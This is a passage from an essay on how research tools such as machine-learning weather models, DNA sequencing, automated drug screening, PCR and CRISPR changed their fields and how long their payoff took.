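Lam and colleagues compared the two on weather from 2018, which was not in the network's training data. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, which covered 69 combinations of weather variable and height at 20 forecast lengths. It did worse mainly in the stratosphere. It also beat Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Huawei had reported. Papers on both models appeared in leading journals in 2023.

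The score was based on squared error, which favours blurred forecasts, and this helped GraphCast. Suppose a storm that lowers the pressure by 20 units is equally likely to arrive at either of two places. A forecast that picks one place is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 units at both, so its expected squared error is 200 per place. A forecast of 10 units at each place is never right, but its squared error is always 100 per place. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to blur, and GraphCast's forecasts do get blurrier as they reach further ahead. To test how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts in the most favourable way, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of targets.

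ECMWF put its own machine-learning model, AIFS, into daily service alongside its physics model on 25 February 2025, and in July added an ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF 2025). AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS in its first year had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics model for most quantities up to 15 days ahead. Its rain and snow forecasts were as accurate up to a day further ahead, an improvement that used to take about a decade. But AIFS underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, as one might expect from its tendency to blur and its coarse grid, whose points are 31 km apart, against 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF still considers the physics model indispensable for fine detail, and upgrades at the end of 2024 gave it its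 largest improvement in over a decade.

The change is most visible in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by September 2026 this model had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than any other public model or the Center's own forecasters, for the second season in a row. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October. The DeepMind model predicted that path from the start, while conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. Lowry's season-long scores are better evidence because Isaias is only one storm. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026)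 reports a gain of up to an extra day of warning, and the company has released the model for anyone to use.

The range is growing too. In December 2026 ECMWF announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports.

### Why this lag was short

ECMWF's daily service began 26 months after GraphCast was announced in December 2022. But researchers had been making coarse global forecasts with neural networks since about 2018. Counted from then, the lag was about seven years, only slightly less than the eight years from the ENIAC forecasts to 1958. The new models, however, had to outperform a system that had improved for decades, while those of the 1950s competed with hand-drawn maps.

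They could do it because other people had already prepared the data. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a record that ECMWF makes by running one modern forecasting system over decades of old observations. The result is a consistent map of the world's weather with no gaps, even over the oceans. GraphCast trained on 39 years of these maps at six-hour intervals, about 57,000 in all, and used 235 million values from each. So the physics models that GraphCast beat had also produced its training data. ECMWF is now making a successor, ERA6, which covers more than 75 years and is due for first release in late 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

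Forecasters also agreed on what counted as a good forecast. GraphCast's 1,380 targets follow ECMWF's existing scorecard and WeatherBench, a public set of tests for machine-learning models. Checking whether its forecasts were correct therefore took very little time or money. Two forecasts a day for a year, at under a minute each, take about 12 hours on one chip, and the actual weather is already on record. But the ERA5 maps for midnight and noon include observations from up to nine hours later, which would have given GraphCast unfair information about the weather it was predicting, so Lam and colleagues started its forecasts only at six in the morning and six in the evening.

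National weather services could adopt AIFS without changing much, since it starts from the same estimate of the current weather as the physics model. This also limits the speedup. Bauer and colleagues note that making the estimate takes a sizeable part of the computing for a forecast. AIFS does not speed up that part. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype network meant to skip this step. It reads the last 30 hours of satellite, balloon, aircraft and station data directly and makes a forecast within minutes of the latest observations, but so far it uses only some of the available observations.

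However, a model cannot make up for missing observations. In February 2014, ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers reran it, holding the model to the best estimate of the weather over one patch of the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind measurements are scarce. This cut the error over Europe by about half.

### Solow's remark and David's dynamos

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had spent heavily on computers while output per hour of work grew slowly, a puzzle that economists called the productivity paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s for about a decade.

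Solow's remark was about the whole economy and has little bearing on research. By 1987, computer forecasts had been useful for almost 30 years and were gaining a day of range per decade. Productivity statistics could hardly have shown this progress, since most people get forecasts free. A research tool can transform a field without changing national output, so flat productivity is weak evidence that a tool has failed and no evidence that it sped up other fields.

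The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners who switched put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines in the order the work required, and a fault in one no longer stopped the rest. But the old buildings still worked, so owners replaced them slowly, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

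David's argument applies to research where a tool raises output only after people reorganize their work around it. American forecasters in 1955 were in that position, and needed three years to replace their hand-drawn starting maps and fix their model. AIFS brought large gains without such a change. The claim that AI in science will repeat the productivity paradox is therefore more plausible for laboratories that would have to rebuild their routines than for fields with a long, clean record for AI to learn from. The history of the dynamo also shows only how long it can take to make familiar goods more cheaply, so it can't tell us how long researchers will take to find something new.

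## DNA sequencing and automated screening: more data without more drugs

Drug companies usually need years of trials on patients to learn whether a new medicine works, whereas weather forecasters learn within days whether a new model is any good. Two tools transformed drug laboratories but did little to shorten this wait. DNA sequencing reads the genetic instructions of living things, and automated screening tests huge numbers of chemicals for an effect on a protein involved in a disease. Both became many times cheaper, yet from 1950 to about 2010 the drug industry got fewer and fewer new medicines for each dollar it spent on research.

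### The price of a genome

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of unit, called bases and abbreviated A, C, G and T. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about 3 billion of them. In 1977 Frederick Sanger, a British biochemist, published a way to read the order of the bases, which most laboratories used for the next 30 years. He had an enzyme copy a piece of DNA many times, using a supply of bases that included a few altered ones. The enzyme could not extend a copy after adding an altered base. With altered T's in the mixture, copies ended at every position where a T belonged, so sorting them by length showed where the T's were. Repeating this with the other three bases gave the order of all the bases in the piece.

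Sequencing soon led to major findings. In 1982, five years after Sanger's paper, several teams found that a gene from a human bladder tumour differed from the normal version by a single base, and that this change was enough to turn cultured cells cancerous.

Sequencing a whole human genome was a much bigger job. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, took about 13 years and ended up in a race with a private company, Celera Genomics. The two sides announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published drafts in February 2001. The project announced a finished sequence in 2003, although researchers did not fill the last gaps until 2021, according to DNA Science. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, estimates that the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often-quoted $2.7 billion is what the United States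 spent on the whole project, including maps, the genomes of other species and research on ethics.

The institute has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds:

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| 2006 | $14 million |
| January 2008 | $3 million |
| October 2008 | $750,000 |
| Mid-2015 | just above $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | under $1,500 |
| 2022 | about $500 |

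That is a 190,000-fold fall, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses the same data. Had the cost halved every two years, in step with Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold. The sharpest drop began in January 2008, when the centres switched from Sanger's method to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once.

NHGRI counts the cost of producing the data, but not of assembling the fragments, finding the variants in them or interpreting the results. The table shows a 190,000-fold fall in the price of reading a gene, but finding out what the gene does has not become cheaper by that much.

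### The same few proteins

Genes carry the instructions for making proteins, and most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, called the drug's target. When the Human Genome Project's scientists published their draft of the genome in 2001, they expected a complete list of genes to "greatly expand the search for suitable drug targets". They also cited a prediction of several thousand targets, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* (2021).

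Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, checked whether researchers had begun studying the newly listed proteins. For each protein in several families, they counted the papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, that mentioned it, and called these counts citations. Their main example was the protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off and are common targets for cancer drugs. Biologists had published a full catalogue of the 518 human kinases in 2002.

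Fifty kinases, about 10% of the family, received 84% of kinase citations from 1950 to 2002. The same 50 received 77% of citations from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least-cited kinases in 2002, about 60% of the family, received 5% of citations in 2009. Three neglected kinases (BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2) quickly became popular, and geneticists had linked all three to human diseases since 2002.

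Isserlin and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Scientists build up expertise in one protein and want to use it. Grant reviewers expect preliminary results and a clear connection to existing knowledge, and may dismiss a proposal on an unknown protein as a "fishing expedition". An unknown protein also tends to lack the complementary inventions that would make it easy to study, such as purified samples, antibodies and chemical probes. A chemical probe is a small molecule that blocks or activates one protein and has little effect on others, so researchers can apply it to a cell and see what changes.

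They tested the last explanation on the nuclear receptors, 48 proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules by switching genes on or off. Researchers had discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what most of them did. All looked like plausible drug targets. Companies then searched the whole group for probes but found good ones for only some. This was close to a natural experiment, because before the search there was little reason to expect the receptors' eventual popularity ranking.

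Research shifted toward receptors with good chemical probes. At first, researchers favoured receptors with a genetic link to disease. By 2009 eight others had become major subjects of research, and the only link Isserlin and colleagues could find between them was that each had a high-quality probe for sale. Chemical tools existed for all 19 of the most-cited receptors, but good ones were available for only 2 of the other 29. Chemists had described molecules for many of the neglected receptors too, but these worked poorly in cells or in the body, or weren't for sale.

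Papers on a receptor tended to become more common after its probe came out, which supports the idea that probes lead to more research. But Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot separate cause from correlation, and companies may have been keener to sell probes for receptors that already interested people. Attention can also concentrate without probes. Selective probes were scarce for ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes, and researchers mostly followed genetic links to disease. The top 10% of channels still received half the citations.

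Research attention has barely become more evenly spread across human proteins since. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every protein gets the same number of papers and 1 if a single protein gets them all. It fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022. Nearly a third of human kinases were still largely unstudied in 2023, according to *Dark kinase annotation, mining, and visualization using the Protein Kinase Ontology*. A US programme chose 162 neglected kinases for new research tools, and by 2021 an open collection of inhibitors, described in *The Kinase Chemogenomic Set (KCGS)*, covered 37 of them.

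Cheap sequencing does detect neglected genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that had measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together these studies found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, most of them already well known. Authors apparently drop the obscure genes when they choose what to write about. A lack of readers doesn't explain this, since across biomedicine papers on less popular genes tend to collect more citations. The best yes-or-no predictor of whether authors highlighted a gene was whether a public repository stocked a plasmid for it (a ring of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells). This fits Isserlin's explanation, though laboratories may instead make plasmids for the genes they already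 study.

Some of the neglect may be sensible. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that genes in a little-studied sample were typically about a quarter as active as the 500 most-studied genes. The little-studied genes also tend to be active in fewer tissues and to have evolved more recently, so they are less likely to have a counterpart in the mouse or the fruit fly. These traits make them harder to study, even with the right probe.

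### Screening by the million

Drug companies adopted high-throughput screening on a large scale in the 1990s. A robot puts the target protein and a different compound in each of the hundreds of tiny wells on a plate. A detector then picks up any signal, such as a change in fluorescence, that shows the compound has affected the protein. Combinatorial chemistry supplied the compounds. Chemists join sets of building blocks in every possible combination instead of making molecules one at a time, so three sets of 100 blocks give 1 million compounds (100 × 100 × 100).

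Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and colleagues estimated in a 2012 review that combinatorial chemistry had raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. They also estimated that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. These methods produced some drugs. The drug companies Bayer and Onyx began screening about 200,000 compounds against one kinase in 1995, and the search led to sorafenib, which US regulators approved for kidney cancer in 2005.

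The same review called the industry's falling productivity Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a fall of about a hundredfold over the whole period. Scannell notes in his essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year while spending climbed.

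The 2012 review proposed four main causes:

1. The "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every older one, and the older ones become cheap when their patents expire. It is as if every new song had to beat the Beatles' catalogue, with the Beatles available for almost nothing. Unbranded copies of older drugs made up a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.
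2. The cautious regulator. Each drug that harms patients leads to stricter rules, and regulators rarely relax them afterwards.
3. The tendency to throw money at the problem. Companies with good profits hired more people and started more projects, which raised costs faster than output.
4. The bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would raise the odds that a drug works in patients, and moved away from older methods that had worked better.

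Economists can dispute the size of the fall because the measure counts every approval equally. A vaccine that billions of people take counts the same as a slightly improved tablet, and the FDA asks for much more evidence today than in the 1950s. But a hundredfold fall is large enough to allow for sizable errors of this kind, and Scannell shows that financial returns on drug research also fell after about 2000.

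### Why a better test beats a faster one

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, developed the fourth cause into a mathematical model. The model uses the predictive validity of an early test, such as an experiment on cells or mice, which is the correlation between candidates' scores on that test and their results on a later, more decisive measure. The final standard is the regulator's verdict. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

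A simplified version shows why. Suppose that test scores and real benefits both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. A company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. On average, the real benefit of that compound, in standard deviations above the average compound, is

ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the highest score to expect among N compounds. This is 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 compounds, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.39 for 100,000, so it grows very slowly.

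| Correlation (ρ) | 1,000 tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds at a correlation of 0.5 picks a better one than a company that tests 10,000 at 0.4. At 0.3, a company has to test 100,000 compounds to do as well as one that tests 1,000 at 0.4.

Errors also compound from one stage to the next. Scannell and Bosley track the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. Each stage multiplies that ratio by the share of good candidates it passes, divided by the share of bad ones it passes. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and three independent tests in a row each pass 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad. Each test improves the ratio eightfold, so the three together improve it 512-fold, and about one in three survivors is good. If each test passes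 20% of the bad candidates instead, the total improvement is only 64-fold, and about one in 17 survivors is good.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the tests in use have become worse on average, because good tests fall out of use once they have helped find effective drugs. Infected mice were excellent predictors of which antibiotics would work in people. Those antibiotics then became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in both the infections and the mice. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the laboratory models are poor. According to Scannell, the roughly 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials in 2018 had been selected with models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

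This history is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the average predictive validity of the industry's tests over 60 years. In the model, a small fall in validity is enough to offset enormous gains in speed. Failures in patients are consistent with the hypothesis. Every drug that enters human trials has first worked in some laboratory model, yet 51% of phase II trials from 2005 to 2015 missed their main goal.

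### The recovery since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals roughly doubled, and by 2025 the ten-year average was 46 a year, according to *High-Quality In Vivo Chemical Probes for Protein Kinases Disclosed in 2024*. Drugs per billion dollars have also risen, though modestly compared with the earlier fall.

Sequencing accounts for part of the increase in drug approvals. Many rare diseases come from a fault in one gene. When researchers know the fault, they can build a laboratory model that predicts results in patients well, and they can select patients who have the fault. Scannell thinks this explains much of the increase. Sequencing has been far less useful for common diseases, in which many genes each have a small effect. Each new drug also has fewer eligible patients, so the rise in approvals overstates the gain in health.

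The field's output, measured in approved drugs, began to rise about 33 years after Sanger's sequencing method and a decade after the draft human genome.

### Genetic evidence and its 21-year lag

Genetics can also help with common diseases because some people are born with a variant that weakens a particular protein, and their health shows roughly what a drug that blocks the protein would do. The best-known case is PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. In 2003 researchers linked it to very high cholesterol in some French families, and others soon found that people with a disabled copy of its gene had low cholesterol and little heart disease. In 2015 US regulators approved the first drugs that block PCSK9. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) calls this success an outlier.

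Minikel, Painter and colleagues made a broader estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug projects. They counted a pair as genetically supported if lists of known links between genes and diseases connected the target's gene to a closely matching disease, and 7.3% of pairs qualified. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the start of human trials to approval. For diseases caused by a single gene, the figure was 3.7. Most of the advantage came in the later trials, which test whether a drug works.

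Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the calculation with software that anyone can run and got 2.63 from the same data. The ratio was 2.92 with a carefully checked public source of trial data, but fell to 1.52 with several public sources pooled. The pooled data contain so many broad or loosely recorded uses that 36% of pairs appear to reach approval, compared with 14% before. This explains part of the drop, because no group can succeed more than 2.8 times as often as one that succeeds 36% of the time. The estimate depends far more on how researchers count trials than on which genetic data they use.

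All these figures are retrospective. In most cases geneticists found the supporting link after the drug project had started, and sometimes after the drug was on sale. Drug developers might do worse when they start from a genetic link and have to find a drug for it. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence did predict later results for single-gene diseases. For common diseases the yield is low. Minikel and colleagues found that large studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes before 2020, excluding its single-gene forms, and that only one of these was the target of a drug on the market.

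If a project without genetic support has a 10% chance of approval and one with support has a 26% chance, the average chance today is 10.8%, because about 5% of projects in trials have support. If companies raised that share to half, the average would be 18%, which would yield two thirds more drugs from the same number of trials. That gain is valuable but small compared with a hundredfold decline.

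By 2024, companies had hardly begun to use genetic evidence to choose drug projects. Among active projects, 4.8% had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of projects no longer in development, and companies had tested drugs in patients for only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairs with genetic support. Minikel and colleagues attribute this partly to how recent most of the evidence is. When a genetic finding did prompt a drug project, the first human trial came an average of 13 years after the finding, and approval after 21 years. At that pace, drugs based on a link found in 2020 would be approved in about 2041.

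### Clinical trials and the first AI-designed drugs

Clinical trials account for much of that lag. Phase I trials test safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works and for the right dose, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A 2019 analysis by Wong, Siah and Lo found that the median trial lasted 1.6 years in phase I, 2.9 in phase II and 3.8 in phase III, about eight years in total. The whole path from laboratory to pharmacy takes 10 to 15 years. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) reports that cancer trials last 30 to 40% longer than others, and that only about 10% of drugs that enter phase I win approval.

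Under the formula for overall speedup, the time spent on trials limits the gains from faster drug design. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and eight of them are trials, a tool that finished all the earlier work instantly would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. Choosing better drug candidates could save more money than choosing them faster. Failed projects account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026), so a company that never failed would spend about a quarter as much per drug.

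AI-designed drugs have followed this pattern so far. DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with Sumitomo Dainippon and promoted as the first of its kind, entered a phase I trial in 2020 and went no further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. Insilico took about 18 months to settle on the molecule and nearly four more years to get its first phase II results. In that 71-patient trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20 millilitres. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the drug works.

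By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch. The candidate furthest along in development was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December that it had succeeded in two phase III trials. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed, because its designers relied mainly on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, with machine learning in support.

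Writing before the current generation of AI models, Scannell expected AI to help mainly with chemistry, which was not the bottleneck. He thought the data on poorly treated diseases were too unreliable for AI to learn from. He also argued that companies invest too little in better disease models. A company can patent a molecule, but once a trial proves that a new way of treating a disease works, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the disease model that revealed it.

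## PCR and CRISPR: tools that spread within a few years

Biologists adopted the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and CRISPR far faster than the microscope. PCR makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, and CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place so that researchers can change a gene. Each appeared in more than a thousand papers a year within six years of its first publication. These two cases show that research tools don't always need decades to matter, although the first CRISPR medicine took 11 years.

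### How PCR copies DNA

DNA has two strands, and each strand can be used to rebuild the other, because A always pairs with T and C with G. PCR uses this pairing to copy DNA in a repeated cycle of three steps. Heating the DNA to about 95°C separates the strands. As the mixture cools, two primers (short pieces of synthetic DNA) attach to the strands, one at each end of the stretch to be copied. An enzyme called DNA polymerase then extends each primer along its strand, so one piece of DNA becomes two.

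After n cycles, each original piece has become

(1 + e)^n

pieces, where e is the share of strands that the enzyme copies in each cycle. If e is 1, 20 cycles make about a million copies and 30 cycles make a billion. The first published test made about 220,000 copies in 20 cycles, which means that e was about 0.85.

### Four years from first copies to a kit

Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of PCR in April 1983. According to Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, his first two experiments failed, and he saw the first sign of DNA copying on 16 December. Cetus's president told the patent lawyer not to neglect more important work for PCR. When Mullis showed a poster about PCR at a company meeting in June 1984, colleagues largely ignored it. Cetus then gave him a year to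 work on PCR full time and added five scientists, who got reliable results that November.

The journal *Science* published the first paper on PCR on 20 December 1985, two years after the method first copied DNA. The paper described using PCR in a test for the mutation that causes sickle-cell disease. Fore and colleagues think that Cetus needed most of those two years to make the method work, though the company also held back publication until it had applied for a patent. Edwin Southern, who invented another DNA technique in 1973, drew diagrams of it for colleagues for two years before he published it.

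PCR was still laborious in 1985. The polymerase came from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and the heating step destroyed it, so someone had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle. The team looked for a replacement in bacteria that live in hot water and chose *Thermus aquaticus*, from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Its polymerase, Taq, survives 95°C. A student had already described Taq in work for a master's degree, but nobody foresaw its importance, according to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*. Russ Higuchi, who joined Cetus in 1986, recalls in *A Memoir of Inventing Real-Time PCR and Developing the ABI 7700* that Taq let the whole reaction run in an unopened tube.

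After that, a machine only had to change the temperature. Cetus and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer began selling one, the thermal cycler, with a kit of ingredients in November 1987. Their joint venture's sales rose from $4 million that year to more than $26 million in 1989. In 1991, more than 1,000 papers cited the original PCR publications.

### A cheap invention with expensive ancestors

Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, puts the cost of inventing PCR at less than a few hundred dollars, a figure that leaves out salaries and the team's later work. Mullis said he needed only a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat.

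It also leaves out the earlier inventions that Mullis could rely on. Researchers in Gobind Khorana's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described a related way of copying DNA nearly 15 years before Cetus perfected PCR. The chemical company DuPont later used their papers in an unsuccessful court challenge to the PCR patents. At the time of Khorana's work, chemists made primers slowly by hand, and hardly anyone knew a gene's sequence well enough to design them. By 1983 biologists had Sanger's sequencing method, and the machines in Mullis's laboratory were making almost more short strands of DNA than its freezer could hold. PCR probably spread so quickly in large part because these complementary inventions already existed.

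Patents don't seem to have slowed the spread of PCR much. Licensed Taq, the enzyme used in PCR, cost nearly twice as much as unlicensed Taq, and many researchers ignored the patents. The Swiss drug company Roche, which bought the rights in 1991, gave a court the names of more than 200 alleged infringers, including scientists at Harvard and Stanford, but sued none of them. Fore and colleagues also found that citations to PCR rose and fell much like citations to two unpatented DNA techniques. That is weaker evidence, because citations to most successful methods rise and then fall, and nobody knows how fast PCR would have spread without patents.

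### Three ways to cut a gene

Biologists had two practical tools for editing genes before CRISPR. Like CRISPR, they cut both strands of the DNA at a chosen site and leave the cell to repair the break. The repair often adds or loses a few bases, which disables the gene. If researchers supply a DNA template, the cell sometimes copies it into the break instead. The three tools differ in how they find the site.

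Zinc-finger nucleases, which date from 1996, are artificial proteins that cut DNA at a chosen site. Each "finger" recognises about three bases, and a row of fingers guides an attached cutting enzyme to the site. The enzyme works only in pairs, so every new target needs two new proteins. How well a finger binds also depends on its neighbours, so proteins designed one finger at a time often failed. TALENs, from 2010, use units that each recognise one base. They were easier to design, but each target still needed two large proteins, whose repetitive genes were awkward to assemble.

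CRISPR comes from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A protein called Cas9 carries a guide RNA, about 20 bases of which match the DNA that Cas9 will cut. In June 2012 Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in a test tube that they could send Cas9 to new sites by changing the guide. The site must lie beside a short signal containing two G's, which occurs about once every eight bases in a random sequence, counting both strands. In January 2013 several teams reported editing genes in human cells with Cas9.

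| | Zinc-finger nucleases | TALENs | CRISPR-Cas9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | 1996 | 2010 | 2012 |
| First edit of a natural gene in human cells | 2005 | 2011 | 2013 |
| Reads the target with | protein, about 3 bases per unit | protein, 1 base per unit | RNA |
| New for each target | two proteins | two proteins | about 20 bases of RNA |

### Why laboratories chose CRISPR

PubMed listed four papers on "CRISPR + Cas9" in 2012, and Stoddard and Fox (2016), in *CRISPR in Nucleic Acids Research*, projected more than 2,000 for 2016. That is a doubling every five or six months. Zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs never spread this quickly. The cut and the repair are similar in all three tools, so comparing them is a fairly good guide to why CRISPR spread faster.

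TALENs also edited human cells within about a year, so CRISPR did not spread faster because it worked in human cells sooner. Shared materials alone do not explain the difference either. Addgene, a non-profit organisation that stores plasmids and posts them to laboratories for a small fee, distributed CRISPR plasmids from early 2013, but it had offered TALEN kits since 2011. The two tools also required mostly the same skills. A laboratory needed to grow cells, put DNA into them and read the sequence afterwards, which many biologists already did every week.

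CRISPR greatly reduced the cost of each new target. A custom pair of zinc-finger nucleases could cost thousands of dollars, and making one's own took experience in protein engineering. With CRISPR, a student could order the DNA for a new guide for tens of dollars and have it in a few days. This low cost made shared plasmids and ordinary lab skills matter much more.

The low price per target also allowed experiments that would have been impractical with custom proteins. In December 2013, 18 months after the test-tube result, researchers in Feng Zhang's laboratory reported a library of about 65,000 guides targeting about 18,000 human genes. They put the guides into a large number of cells, roughly one guide per cell, and treated melanoma cells with a cancer drug. The guides in the surviving cells showed which genes, when disabled, made the cancer resistant to the drug.

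The comparison is imperfect because CRISPR arrived last. *Mapping the coevolution, leadership and financing of research on viral vectors* traces citations between thousands of papers on gene technologies and finds that CRISPR research built on the two earlier tools. By 2012 biologists knew how cells repair cut DNA and how to measure whether an edit had worked. Learning this took up some of the nine years that zinc-finger nucleases needed to reach a natural human gene.

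Paper counts measure how much a tool is used, but they are a poor measure of how much biologists discovered with it. CRISPR can disable almost any gene, even one whose protein has no chemical probe. But between 2013 and 2022, while CRISPR was spreading, research attention became only slightly more evenly distributed across human proteins.

### Eleven years to a medicine

| Milestone for CRISPR | Date | Lag from June 2012 |
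|---|---|---|
| Edited human cells | January 2013 | 6 months |
| First patient given CRISPR-edited cells | October 2016 | 4 years |
| First approved therapy | November 2023 | 11 years |
| First treatment made for one patient | February 2025 | nearly 13 years |
| US decision on the first therapy that edits inside the body | due March 2027 | nearly 15 years |

The first approved CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, treats sickle-cell disease, the disease that the first PCR paper tested for. It restarts production of fetal haemoglobin, the form of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein that people make before birth, and leaves the mutation in place. A gene called *BCL11A* normally shuts this production down later. Doctors take blood stem cells from the patient, and a factory uses CRISPR to disable the switch that keeps *BCL11A* active in red blood cells. The patient has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow,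 then gets the edited cells back. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023. US regulators approved it for sickle-cell disease that December and for beta-thalassaemia, a related disease, in January 2024, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. The gene-editing supplier Synthego reports that US regulators extended the approval to children as young as two in July 2026.

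Four obstacles account for most of the wait between editing human cells and treating patients.

Cas9 is much harder to get into a patient's organs than into cells in a dish. Blood diseases were treated first because doctors can take out blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. The liver is the next easiest target because it readily absorbs lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that can carry the instructions for making a gene editor through the blood. Most other organs are harder to reach.

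Cas9 sometimes cuts at sites that resemble the target, and doctors cannot undo an edit. US regulators therefore ask companies to monitor patients for up to 15 years. Intellia Therapeutics, an American gene-editing company, paused two late-stage trials of a liver treatment in October 2025 after a patient developed severe liver damage. The patient died the next month.

**Trials.** The first patient received Casgevy in 2019, so testing it in people took more than four years, around 40% of the whole lag. Trials were also expensive. The Innovative Genomics Institute (2024), a research centre in California, reported that their cost, together with scarce investment, had led CRISPR companies to lay off staff and drop early projects in favour of their most advanced ones.

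**Manufacture.** Each patient's cells are a separate batch of Casgevy, and producing one takes months.

Intellia's lonvo-z does not need a separate batch for each patient, because every patient gets the same infusion. It treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited disease that causes sudden and sometimes fatal swelling, by disabling a gene in the liver. Its development has taken six years so far, according to Clinical Research News' *Coming Soon* (2026). Global Genes' *FDA Grants Priority Review to Intellia’s One-Time CRISPR Treatment for HAE* (2026) reports that in a phase III trial with 80 patients, those who received it had 87% fewer attacks than the placebo group. The FDA is due to decide by 10 March 2027.

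### A medicine for one child

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a fault in a liver enzyme that lets ammonia build up in the blood. About half of babies with the condition die in early infancy. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Penn Medicine treated him with a base editor, a tool derived from CRISPR that changes a single DNA base without cutting both strands. They designed and manufactured it within six months of his birth, according to *CRISPR Technology*, a review of the field.

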